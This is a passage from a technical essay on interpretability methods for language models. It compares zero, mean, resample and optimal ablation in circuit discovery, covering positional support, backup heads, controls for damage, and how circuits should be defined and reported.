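The clean and corrupted prompts share their first 16 tokens. Later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so resampling leaves every component unchanged at those 16 positions, including components outside the circuit. If one of these outside components stores the identity of the preceding token at the target's position, resampling preserves that information. Averaging over prompts with random tokens removes it, because the average no longer identifies any particular token. The drop from resampled values to averages therefore comes at least partly from losing prompt-specific information.

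A search that resamples can also discard a connection that matters only at the first 16 positions without penalty, because the connection has the same value on both prompts. But the search did find at least some of these early steps, since previous-token heads appeared more often than expected in the core shared by all the circuits.

The drop in accuracy from mean ablation to zero ablation is better evidence that components outside the circuit provide constant support. Both methods remove the identity of the tokens, but only mean ablation keeps what is the same at each position in every prompt. In Pythia 410M, accuracy is 0.38 with mean ablation and almost zero with zero ablation. But Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the collapse more broadly to zeroing most of the model's connections, which produces activations that never occur in normal use. Their results don't separate this kind of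 damage from the loss of something the circuit uses.

If the circuits do lose something specific, it may be attention to the first token rather than relative position, since Pythia uses rotary embeddings. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the connections of heads that attend mainly to the first token, the circuits' accuracy fell from 90% to 22% in Pythia 160M and from 96% to 77% in Pythia 410M. This is only weak evidence, because removing the same number of random connections lowered accuracy even more, and the first-token heads may also contribute content that varies.

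In the three larger models, accuracy was at most 0.5% under edge-level zero ablation. When the test kept all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, accuracy under zero ablation was between 35% and 90%. Much of the missing support therefore came from components already in the circuit, through connections that the search had dropped. If a circuit fails under zero ablation, a tester could try restoring these connections before looking for new heads.

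Mean ablation can also underestimate how well a small circuit works alone. In the three larger models, the connections common to all five conditions had accuracies of 51%, 42% and 12% when the other connections carried resampled values, but at most 0.5% when they carried averages.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same models on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are" when a nearby noun differs in number from the subject. With resampled values, the circuits kept about 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy. With zeros, accuracy fell to between 0.33 and 0.51. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the circuits did no better than chance, and in some models they did worse.

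The choice of replacement can also affect a study's conclusions about mechanisms. With resampling, connections found for only one range of token frequencies helped slightly more on that range than on the others. This accuracy advantage was 0.016 to 0.029 and statistically significant in all five models. With zeros it shrank to at most 0.012, and with averages it was no longer significant in any model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from resampling.

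The zero-ablation result only weakly supports that conclusion in the three larger models, because accuracy near zero leaves hardly any room for an advantage. The averages leave more room, so they are more informative. On the second task, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the replacement values directly and found no difference that was significant after correction for multiple tests. They point out that a result that is significant under one replacement but not another doesn't by itself show that the two replacements give different results.

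### Components that push against the answer

Zeroing the complement can also make the test easier, though it has looked harsher so far. It removes components that lower the score of the right answer, so a circuit can produce that answer partly because those components are gone.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measures how strongly a model's components oppose the token it predicts. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and divided it into 46,080 components, each a single MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. He then calculated how much each component raises or lowers the predicted token's logit. The total push against the token was typically 20 times the net push towards it. For a net push of 1 unit, this means that some components contribute about 21 units in favour of the token and others about 20 units against it. Across 18 models, the opposition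 was typically seven times the net push.

Many components across the model each contribute a little to this opposition. Oskin looked for groups of components that suppress one particular rival, so that removing them would make the model predict that rival, but found none. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, by contrast, are two identifiable heads with a large effect on one task.

Oskin then looked for the smallest set of components that could reproduce a prediction when every other component at the final position was set to zero and the other positions ran normally. His search started with components whose removal changed the prediction. If the set failed, the search found a member that had lost its input and restored the upstream components that supplied that input. Once the set worked, the search removed any unnecessary members.

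The median set had eight components, a striking result for zero ablation given how completely the circuits in the larger Pythia models had failed. Eight components chosen at random never reproduced the token in 115 predictions, and the eight with the largest contributions did so only 7% of the time, so the lack of competition doesn't fully explain the result. The sets also depend on context. When Oskin kept a set at a position where the model would normally predict a different token, the set produced its original token in only 7% of cases.

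But zero ablation did make some predictions easy. With nothing kept at the final position, the model still produced the right token 12% of the time from the token embedding alone. Oskin excluded these cases because the correct predictions could not be attributed to any circuit, and he notes that zeroing everything else "also deletes the competition".

He also says that the choice of replacement matters a great deal in this kind of test, but much less in a test that removes the important components and keeps the rest. In the removal test, the effects of zeros, averages and resampled values on the same predictions differed by at most seven percentage points. A large contribution disappears whichever value replaces it, whereas in the keep-only test the replacement supplies almost everything at that position.

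As a check, Oskin replaced the removed components with a fixed linear map from one layer to the next, which approximates what a layer normally adds to the stream. A slightly different search found sets with a median of 18 components using this map and 16 using zeros. This is good evidence that small sets aren't just a result of zeroing. However, the map's output still depends on the prompt, so this isn't a total ablation in Li and Janson's sense, and the map alone produced the right token for a quarter of predictions.

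### Does it help to add the missing inputs?

If a circuit fails because its components have lost their inputs, restoring the sources of those inputs should fix it. Oskin tried this by starting with the components that contribute most to the prediction and adding the upstream components that supply 90% of each MLP neuron's input. He then repeated the step for the components he had added, and so on. This added about 1.6% of the model.

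On 150 predictions, the expanded set preserved 60%, while an equally large set of top contributors preserved 65%. In the released GPT-2, the expanded set preserved 65% and the top contributors 87%. The expanded set did better in a smaller test on 28 predictions, preserving 54% against 32%, but the margin of error on each of those percentages is about 19 points, so the difference could easily have been chance.

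Tracing inputs upstream, at least in this form, therefore isn't a reliable way to make a circuit work alone. But the method traced only the inputs of MLP neurons, not what determines where attention heads attend. It would miss a head that supplies position to a previous-token head, so the result has little bearing on positional support. Oskin's more successful search restored inputs only where a circuit member had failed, and checked the prediction as it went.

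### When zeros are harsher and when they are milder

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose the circuit, with its constant support in place, pushes the right answer ahead of its strongest rival by $s$. If the support is removed, only a fraction $g$ of this push remains. The components outside the circuit also push against the answer by a constant amount $b$, perhaps because they favour common words on every prompt. The answer's lead is then

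$$\text{lead with averages} = s - b, \qquad \text{lead with zeros} = g\,s$$

Averages keep both the support and the opposition, while zeros remove both. Zeros are the milder test when

$$b > (1-g)\,s$$

that is, when the opposition they remove is larger than the push the circuit loses. Take $s = 4$ and $b = 3$, which gives a lead of 1 with averages. If the circuit barely needs its support and $g$ is 0.9, the lead with zeros is 3.6. If the circuit depends heavily on its support and $g$ is 0.1, the lead with zeros is only 0.4. Resampling keeps the support too, but it can add a push towards the other prompt's answer, as it did in the sports task.

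The size of $b$ depends on the measure. A logit difference between "Mary" and "John" isn't affected by components that favour "the", because they don't help either name. Averages over sentences with random names also shouldn't particularly favour either one. On the indirect-object task, zero ablation therefore removes little constant opposition but may remove a good deal of support, so it should usually be the harsher test. The same reasoning applies to the choice between "is" and "are", where the circuits fell to chance or below. When the right token has to beat the whole vocabulary, as in Oskin's test, there is much more opposition to remove.

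The copying task in Pythia also requires the right token to beat the whole vocabulary, and yet zeros were far harsher there. In the simple model, this means that $g$ was close to zero. The tests differed in ways that could explain this:

- Bayat Makou and colleagues zeroed connections at every position, while Oskin zeroed components only at the last one. The attention channels he kept could still read normal values from all the earlier positions.
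- Oskin searched with zeros and tested with zeros, so his sets could include any support they needed at that position. The Pythia circuits came from a search that resampled, which had no reason to keep constant support.
- The models also differ. Oskin left out the Pythia family because its attention heads and MLPs run in parallel, while his method assumes that each MLP reads what the attention heads in its layer have just written.

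Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

Layer normalisation complicates any score based on logit differences, because it magnifies the circuit's output when the final stream is shorter. If zeroing the complement halves the stream's length, a circuit that supplies only 45% of the original difference between two names would score 90%. Rescaling can't change which token ranks first, so tests like Oskin's avoid this problem. A tester using zeros could report how often the right answer ranks first as well as the average logit difference.

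It also helps to test an empty circuit with each type of replacement value. In Miller and colleagues' sports task, the empty circuit's accuracy was about 33% with averages and 0% with resampled values. A circuit with 40% accuracy would therefore improve on it by about 7 percentage points with averages and 40 with resampled values.

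## Telling support from damage and from backup

Zeroing a component can break a circuit even if the component supplies nothing the circuit uses. When a component matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, a tester therefore has at least three explanations to consider:

- The component supplies fixed information, such as a position code, and zeros delete it. Restoring that information alone should repair the circuit, and falsifying it should cause a predictable error.
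- Zeros push later layers into states that never occurred in training, and those layers respond badly. Other unfamiliar values should do similar harm, and the resulting errors should have little to do with what the component normally writes.
- The component supplies something that varies between prompts, but other components make up for the loss when an average removes it. Averaging the component together with its backups should then reveal the need.

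Support and damage can also occur together. For example, a head might supply a position code that the circuit needs and also add a large constant vector whose absence disturbs everything downstream.

### A feature that depends on the type of ablation

A hobbyist's forum post from 2026 describes an experiment on Gemma-2-2B in which zero ablation and mean ablation gave opposite results. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to split the residual stream at the end of layer 12 into more interpretable features. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, which an induction head would help detect.

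To find the head responsible, the experimenter ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time. The 2,000 synthetic prompts each contained a pair of tokens, a short gap, and then the first token of the pair again. The table shows how the feature's activation changed.

| Head | Zeros | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | −57% | +7% |
| 12.0 | −19% | +4% |
| 12.6 | −12% | +1% |
| 12.2 | about 0% | +14% |

The experimenter had half-drafted a write-up presenting head 12.3 as the source of the feature when the mean-ablation results came in. Unlike that feature, a second one fell by about 30% when we ablated head 12.6, whether we replaced the head's output with zero or with its mean, as we'd expect if the head contributes something that varies between prompts.

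The experimenter attributes the result on head 12.3 to damage, because head outputs were never exactly zero during training. This may be right, but lost support would produce the same numbers. Mean ablation keeps the head's overall mean $m$ and zero ablation removes it, so comparing them shows that the feature is sensitive to losing $m$, but not why.

Lost positional information is a less likely explanation here. The feature didn't fall under mean ablation, and the published code appears to use one average per head for all positions. If it does, mean ablation removed the positional information too.

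A simpler possibility is that zeroing head 12.3 lowers the feature by removing part of its input, without making any layer malfunction. This could happen if the head's average output points partly in the direction that the feature reads, since only normalisation and the layer's own MLP come between the head and the point where the autoencoder reads the stream. A tester could check this by restoring only the part of the average that lies along that direction.

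The evidence is also limited to one model, one layer and synthetic prompts, and the effect sizes come from a single run. The experimenter did not try resampling and couldn't rule out that other heads took over under mean ablation.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least harm, replaces the output of a component $a$ with

$$a^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid do(a = c)),\; M(x)\big)$$

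where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the component's average and improve it by gradient descent.

The method depends on distinguishing two kinds of harm that a replacement can do. It can delete information about the prompt that the model needs, or it can inject misleading information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". In spoofing, the new value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict the rest of the stream in a way that no training text did.

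For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers, and only one component carries the information about which is right. If that information is removed, a sensible output gives each answer 50%, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component's output is instead replaced with its output from the opposite prompt, the model gives the wrong answer 100% and the loss is infinite.

All total ablations delete the same information about the prompt, so any difference in loss between them must come from the replacement values they insert. None can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a randomly drawn replacement is a mixture of constants. Optimal ablation uses this best constant, so its loss is an upper limit on the harm from deletion.

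On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small separately. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling, and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. At least 89% of the harm from zeroing a typical component therefore had nothing to do with losing prompt-specific information. (They left the first token's activations alone, so the harm from zeros doesn't include losing the constant vector that many heads read there.)

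That 89% should not all be attributed to damage. In the constructed example, head U writes the same codes on every prompt, so the best constants at each position are the codes themselves, and optimal ablation adds no loss. By Li and Janson's definition, the entire loss from zeroing U is therefore spoofing, even though zeroing U removes the codes that head D uses to find the previous token. Optimal ablation separates the loss of prompt-specific information from all other effects, so it groups lost constant support with damage.

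Whether the constants can vary by position also matters. For single components, Li and Janson fitted a separate constant at each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant after that. For circuits, they fitted one constant per component and used it at every position after the first. A single constant can't encode position, so in the example it would do no better than the pooled mean, however well the tester chose it.

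Even with this restriction, optimal ablation gave the lowest losses on circuits. For indirect-object circuits with 1,000 connections, its loss was 62% lower than with mean ablation, 88% lower than with resampling, and 32% lower than with values from the same sentence with different names. Mean ablation used a separate average for each position, whereas optimal ablation's shared constants contained no positional information.

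This suggests that a circuit of that size can work without positional constants from outside it. But the search chose the connections and the constants together, so the circuit could have included any connections that supplied position. The averages also mixed several sentence templates, which may have made them worse. The circuit comparison did not include zero ablation.

Circuits that researchers found by hand also compare better with optimised circuits under optimal ablation. With the other replacement values, optimised circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-found indirect-object circuit, despite having fewer connections. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, the corresponding differences were 70% to 84% with the other values and 42% with optimal ablation.

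Li and Janson take this as a sign that misleading replacement values had made the circuits found by hand look worse than they are. That seems plausible, but constants fitted to help a circuit may also make it work in a way the full model never uses. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think a model is unlikely to contain many unused mechanisms for a complex task.

### Heads that take over

A low loss under optimal or mean ablation can also mean that another component has compensated for the ablated one. Wang and colleagues found this when checking whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of all three known name movers with averages, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

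Other heads had begun to supply the right name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effect on the output and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the subject's name. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup behavior may come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favors models that still work without them, but they did not test this.

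A name mover's output depends on the names in the prompt, yet mean-ablating all three name movers did almost no harm. A component may therefore supply something that varies between prompts even if mean-ablating it does little harm. If zero ablation had done more harm for some unrelated reason, a tester could easily have mistaken the name movers for components that supply something constant.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a way to find such backups. The tester first ablates each candidate head in the intact model and measures how much the output changes. The tester then ablates a chosen set $S$, such as the three name movers, and measures the effect of each candidate again. A candidate $u$ is scored by how much its effect has grown:

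$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over prompts. It covers the whole vocabulary, so the tester doesn't need to specify the right answer.

Testing heads one at a time in the intact model can miss backups. Suppose the push towards the right answer is $q + (1-q)\,b$, where $q$ is 1 if the main heads are working and 0 if they aren't, and $b$ is the backup's output. Changing $b$ has an effect only when $q$ is 0, so in the intact model the backup looks just like a head that never matters.

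Gong and colleagues tested the method on the indirect-object circuit. Zeroing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They also measured how often a known backup ranked above a head that isn't one. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Replacement | One head at a time | Conditional co-ablation |
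|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resampled value | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random value with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The scores are similar for all four replacements, so the result isn't specific to zero ablation. But the means were pooled over token positions, and the resampled values came from randomly chosen positions. None of the four reliably preserves positional information, so we can't tell from their agreement how the ranking would change if that information were preserved.

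Two further checks make general damage an unlikely explanation. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of only 0.40, so finding the backups depends on *which* heads are missing. Holding layer normalisation at its normal scale raised the main score from 0.941 to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

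These high scores don't mean the method picks out exactly the right heads, since only four of its top eight were known backups. Its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The same approach could reveal a supporting component whose role is hidden by another. Suppose a second head V also supplies positional information to head D, in separate directions, and adds another 5 to D's score for the previous token. With both U and V present, D gives that token more than 99.9% of its attention. Removing either one lowers this to 98%, and removing both lowers it to 25%.

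V doesn't have to change its behaviour when U disappears, because D's attention was already so close to 100% that halving the attention score has little effect. Something similar might explain why redirecting head 4.11 in GPT-2 made so little difference.

To check whether backups are hiding a component's varying contribution, researchers can replace the component and its suspected backups with their per-position averages, first separately and then together. If the component's output is constant at each position, its average equals its normal output, so including it in the joint ablation adds no harm. If averaging the component does substantial harm only when the backups are averaged too, it was supplying something that varies.

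### Controls for damage

The following three controls can help separate lost positional support from damage. They are suggestions based on the constructed example, not an established protocol. They assume the prompts are aligned and the tester has already computed the component's average at each position.

The tester can start by restoring only the positional part of the component's output, replacing the output at position $p$ with $b_p$, the average output at that position minus the overall mean $m$. If the circuit recovers, the positional part is enough without the rest of the output. In the example, D's attention on position 3 returns to 0.96, compared with 0.25 when only $m$ is restored.

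If the circuit recovers with $m$ but not with $b_p$, the result is ambiguous in the same way as the Gemma experiment. Later layers may use $m$ as an offset, or they may just fail without it. These two explanations can be hard to tell apart for layers that have always received $m$.

Li and Janson describe a related test that keeps the part of an output lying in chosen directions and replaces the rest with an optimal constant. The test applies to any claim about which directions matter, so a tester could choose the directions in which the positional averages differ.

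In the next control, the tester replaces every output with the average for its position, but swaps the averages for positions 2 and 3. In the example, D at position 4 attends to the position with the code $e_3$, which is now position 2. Its scores for the four positions become 0, 5, 0 and 0, so it gives 0.98 of its attention to position 2 and copies the wrong token.

General damage wouldn't be expected to produce that particular error. The swap reuses the same vectors, so it doesn't introduce an unusual length or a value that the component wouldn't normally write. The tester should choose two positions whose tokens would lead to different answers, so that the predicted mistake shows up in the output as well as in the attention pattern.

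Heimersheim and Janiak produced a specific error of this kind by swapping head 0.4's attention pattern. Wang and colleagues also produced one by reversing the position signal, but that signal varies with the answer, so it isn't constant support.

A swap can still fail if another source keeps supplying the correct position, because the swap may then have no effect on the circuit or make it behave incoherently. Only the predicted error is good evidence of support, since a general drop in performance after the swap doesn't show whether the component supports the circuit.

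The last control uses a random vector with the same length (norm) as the component's output. One of its two versions replaces the output with this vector, which roughly preserves the length in the stream but removes the information. If the circuit recovers, zero ablation probably did harm by changing the layer normalisation scale. If the circuit still fails, the tester has learned little, because either lost support or damage from unfamiliar values could explain the failure.

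*Adding* the random vector to the normal output is more informative. If the vector is as long as the output, adding it moves the output as far as zeroing does but leaves the position code in place. If this does about as much harm as zeroing, the later layers may be sensitive to any disturbance of that size. If it does little harm, the harm from zeroing is more likely due to lost information.

The table shows where D attends from position 4 in each case. The figures for random vectors assume a stream with several hundred dimensions, where a random vector hardly overlaps with the position codes.

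| What replaces U's output | Attention on position 2 | Attention on position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overall mean only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Positional part only | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Mean per position | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Mean per position, with 2 and 3 swapped | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Random vector | about 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Normal output plus random vector | about 0.01 | about 0.98 |

Real models are less tolerant of noise than this example. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting the second "John" in indirect-object sentences, replacing it with the other name and adding strong random noise to its embedding. They then restored the normal outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers.

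On a scale where 0 is the corrupted model and 1 is the normal one, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after the name replacement but only to 0.49 after the noise. The name movers' attention also returned almost to normal after the name replacement, but not after the noise. Zhang and Nanda take these results as tentative evidence that noise disrupts mechanisms beyond the information it was meant to remove, and warn that ablations can cause the same problem.

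A single random vector may also happen to point in a direction that later layers use, so the tester should average over many draws. It also helps to repeat the test on other heads whose removal changes the model's output by a similar amount, as Gong and colleagues did with their matched sets. If zeroing those heads disrupts the circuit in the same way, the original result is weak evidence of what the suspected supporting component supplies.

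## Deciding what belongs to the circuit, and reporting it

Even if the controls for damage give a clear result and a tester knows that an outside head supplies the circuit with a position code, the tester still has to decide whether to count that head as part of the circuit. At least three answers are possible, and they require different tests.

### Everything the behaviour needs

Under the broadest definition, a circuit includes everything the model needs to produce the behaviour from scratch. Zero ablation suits this definition because it removes all support from the ablated components. In an online discussion of Miller and colleagues' paper, one commenter argued that zero ablation is the right choice for finding out how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch.

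Including the source of the position codes in the circuit makes most sense if the aim is to take the circuit out of the model and run it alone. The compiled model X-Proportion can't attend to the right characters without position codes, so a circuit that omits their source isn't a working algorithm.

The drawback is that circuits grow towards the whole model. Every behaviour in GPT-2 needs the embeddings, and many probably need the first MLP and the special vector at the first token. If every circuit lists all of these, it becomes hard to see which components are specific to a task.

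Zero ablation doesn't reliably find everything the model uses, either. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces they could switch off separately. In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gave "her" a probability of 58.6% after "lost". With all but six pieces switched off, the probability rose to 89.5%, so the six looked like a complete circuit.

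Braun and colleagues then let an optimiser switch the omitted pieces back on, fully or partly, in whatever combination did the most harm. The probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. When they searched for a circuit that could withstand this, they found one with 150 pieces, for which the optimiser could lower the probability only to 44.3%.

The six pieces are enough to produce "her" when nothing competes with them, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. The larger circuit, which also covers only one word in one sentence, has 25 times as many pieces, and Braun and colleagues say that even this one doesn't quite capture all the relevant computation. A good score under zero ablation is therefore not enough to show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

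### Only what varies

A narrower definition takes the context as given and counts only the components that turn the varying part of the input into the answer. Mean and resample ablation suit this definition, as long as the replacement values preserve the context. Its advantage is that it gives short answers to specific questions, such as why GPT-2 chooses "Mary" over "John", because it leaves out the components that any English sentence needs.

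The drawback is that the circuit may stop working when the context changes. Which components count as part of the circuit also depends on what the reference prompts have in common, as an example from OpenAI shows. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then pruned the models to find a small circuit for each of 20 tasks.

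In one task, the model must predict `.add` or `+=` after a variable name, depending on whether the variable started as a set or a string. When the variable is always called `current`, the model seems to work in two steps. One head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. A later head matches that name and copies the type to the end of the prompt.

The name is the same whether the right answer is `.add` or `+=`, so the first head's output doesn't vary with the answer. Whether a search has to include this head depends on the replacement value:

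| Replacement for the copying head's output | Is the variable's name still there? | Must the circuit include the head? |
|---|---|---|
| Output on a prompt with the same name but the other type | Yes | No |
| Mean per position, with the same name in every prompt | Yes | No |
| Mean per position, with many different names | No | Yes |
| Mean over all the training text | No | Yes |
| Zeros | No | Yes |

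The table assumes that prompts are aligned and that no other head copies the name. Gao and colleagues note, as in the first row, that patching between two prompts with the same variable name misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, and they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. The same head can therefore be in or out of the circuit, depending on the reference distribution.

A change of context can also make a circuit fail outright. A 2026 replication of the OpenAI work, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, used two-layer models trained on short stories. One task had prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him" to match the first name. The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name.

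The experimenter ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right on 81% of such prompts. The experimenter used zero ablation, so averages can't have caused these failures. A circuit can exploit a regularity in a narrow set of prompts whichever replacement value the experimenter chooses.

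### No circuit without a stated test

Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit is undefined until someone specifies the prompts, the ablation and the metric. They advise researchers to use zero ablation if they want the indirect-object circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if they want to take that behavior as given.

The advice about zero ablation also depends on the metric. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the logit difference, so a search could drop it even with zero ablation. To find the mechanism that makes the model predict a name rather than another word, the tester would also need a metric that compares names with other words, such as the probability of "Mary" among all possible next tokens.

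This position doesn't really replace the two definitions above. When the commenter in the online discussion said that a clear enough question has a correct ablation, one of the paper's authors agreed and said they had been trying to make the same point. A tester who wants a circuit that works from scratch can say so and use zeros, while one who takes the context as given can say what that context is and choose averages that preserve it. Miller and colleagues' rule makes this choice explicit but leaves it to the tester.

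Under this rule, two teams that find different circuits for the same prompts haven't necessarily contradicted each other, and neither can claim to have found *the* circuit without saying how they tested it. The rule also covers choices that don't fit either definition neatly, such as an average over all the training text.

A circuit can pass a clearly stated test without accurately describing the model. In the 2026 replication, the experimenter invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about Leo with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. The prompts, ablation and metric were all clear, but the full model presumably never makes these predictions.

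A faithfulness measure would detect this case, because it compares the circuit with the full model instead of with the correct answers, but it wouldn't detect every case. In the same experiments, one head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The circuit still reached the right answer because it kept only value channels that respond strongly to names.

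### The dispute over mean ablation

Mean ablation may also be a poor choice for the narrower definition. In an appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (2022), Chan and colleagues give three reasons to prefer resampling when testing the claim that a component doesn't matter.

One objection to zero and mean ablation is that they can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. If a component's outputs lie on a ring, for example, their average is in the empty centre.

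Mean ablation can also affect the measured score unpredictably. Suppose a model predicts a number, and mean-ablating a component that is irrelevant to the prompt raises every prediction by 1. If the right answer is 10 and the model would have predicted 12, its error grows from 2 to 3 and the component looks useful. If it would have predicted 8, the error shrinks from 2 to 1 and the component looks harmful.

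Lastly, mean ablation removes variation that the model may depend on. Chan and colleagues imagine a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3. It normally uses M1 and M2, but because of dropout during training it has learned to use M3 when M2 is missing. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation makes M2 look missing, so the model switches to M3 and M2 seems irrelevant. If M2's output is replaced with a resampled value instead, M2 still looks active, so the model relies on it and performs much worse.

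None of these objections concerns lost support, since resampling also lets a circuit omit a component that supplies only constant information. The first objection can still affect support if the prompts aren't aligned, as in the earlier example where half the reference prompts began with an extra token. If $f(x,y)$ is the head's attention to the right token on prompt $x$ with replacement values $y$, then

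$$f\big(x, \mathbb{E}[y]\big) = 0.60, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y)\big] = 0.98$$

The average result over many resampled runs can therefore be quite different from the result of one run with averaged values.

Gao and colleagues pruned their models with mean ablation and responded to each objection. They say unnatural states matter only if the circuit depends on the omitted nodes, and that such states should harm performance much more often than they help. Unpredictable effects probably add noise and make the circuits look worse on average. For the last objection, they also found that removing the circuit from the full model destroys the model's performance. They accept that this makes the problem less likely but doesn't eliminate it.

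The removal check is useful, but a wrong circuit could pass it, as the three modules show. A circuit consisting of M1 and M3 works with M2 at its average, because M3 takes over. Removing M1 and M3 from the full model breaks it, because the model cannot work without M1. The circuit passes both tests even though the model normally uses M2 instead of M3. Removing each member separately would expose the mistake, since removing M3 alone has no effect.

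The claim that unnatural states usually do harm is also less reassuring when a search chooses what to ablate. Even if most combinations of ablated nodes hurt the model, the search can settle on one of the few that help. The replication shows that this can happen, but it used zero ablation, so it doesn't show how often it happens with mean ablation. The experimenter chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it took about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. A comment on the post reports the opposite, that mean ablation generally gives smaller circuits.

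Some of the nodes those circuits left out may have provided constant support. The experimenter ranked nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, and found that the circuits contained few of the top 20 or so. The missing nodes were often hard to interpret and active on almost every input. The experimenter suspects that they keep activations within their normal range, much like a constant bias. But the same pattern appeared when ablation replaced activations with their averages, which preserves a constant bias, so these nodes probably do something else as well.

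The OpenAI study and Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects both used mean ablation, but their averages also differ. Gao and colleagues, in the OpenAI study, fixed each deleted node at its average over the training text, apparently with one value for all positions. That removes information about position and template, which Wang and colleagues' averages preserved, so the OpenAI circuits have to include the nodes that supply it. The OpenAI test is therefore closer to requiring a circuit that works without information from nodes outside it.

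Even a pooled average preserves a fixed offset, and one of the OpenAI circuits uses such an offset. To close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, a head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The query that directs this attention is nearly constant. Fixing it at one value raised the loss on the training text by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for zeroing the head's output. A search that replaces removed parts with their averages could drop the query channel with almost no increase in loss. If the search set the channel to zero instead, the head would attend to every token equally, so its signal would weaken as the text got longer.

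Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. That standard requires a circuit to keep working when each omitted node takes any value it had on the training text, and in early experiments this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. However, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that a wrong hypothesis can still pass if the replacements help on some inputs and hurt on others, so that the effects cancel out in the average loss.

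### Making positions part of the circuit

Some of the disagreement about what belongs to a circuit comes from treating a component as the same at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay et al., 2025) instead scores each connection separately at each position. A connection might matter only at the second "John", in which case only that instance belongs to the circuit.

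Haklay and colleagues found two problems with adding up a connection's scores over positions. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, its scores can cancel, making an important connection look useless. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. By comparison, using one method on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%.

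They score the links between positions by estimating how a head's output at one position would change if its query there, or its key or value at an earlier position, came from another prompt. On a task about comparing years, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than position-blind circuits and were just as faithful.

The method handles prompts of different lengths by dividing the text into labelled spans. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled as the subject of a sentence about how long something lasted, even though "Black Plague" has more tokens. A language model can write and apply the labels, and on most tasks the resulting circuits were about as good as those based on labels written by people. The spans have to appear in the same order in every prompt, so the method can't combine sentences with different structures.

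This method determines where a component belongs to the circuit, but not whether supporting components should count as part of it. Like other forms of patching, it can't detect a head that writes the same position code on both prompts, so such a head scores zero at every position.

It also doesn't determine what should replace the omitted connections. Haklay and colleagues used values from altered prompts on two tasks. On a third task, about gender bias, they used averages because different ways of altering the prompts would have revealed different components.

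Their labelled spans could also be used for averaging, though they don't propose this. Averaging a component's output over all the subjects in a set of prompts would preserve information about grammatical role even if the subjects were at different token positions. It would blur positional information based on counting tokens, so a tester would need to know which of the two the circuit uses.

### A form for reporting circuits

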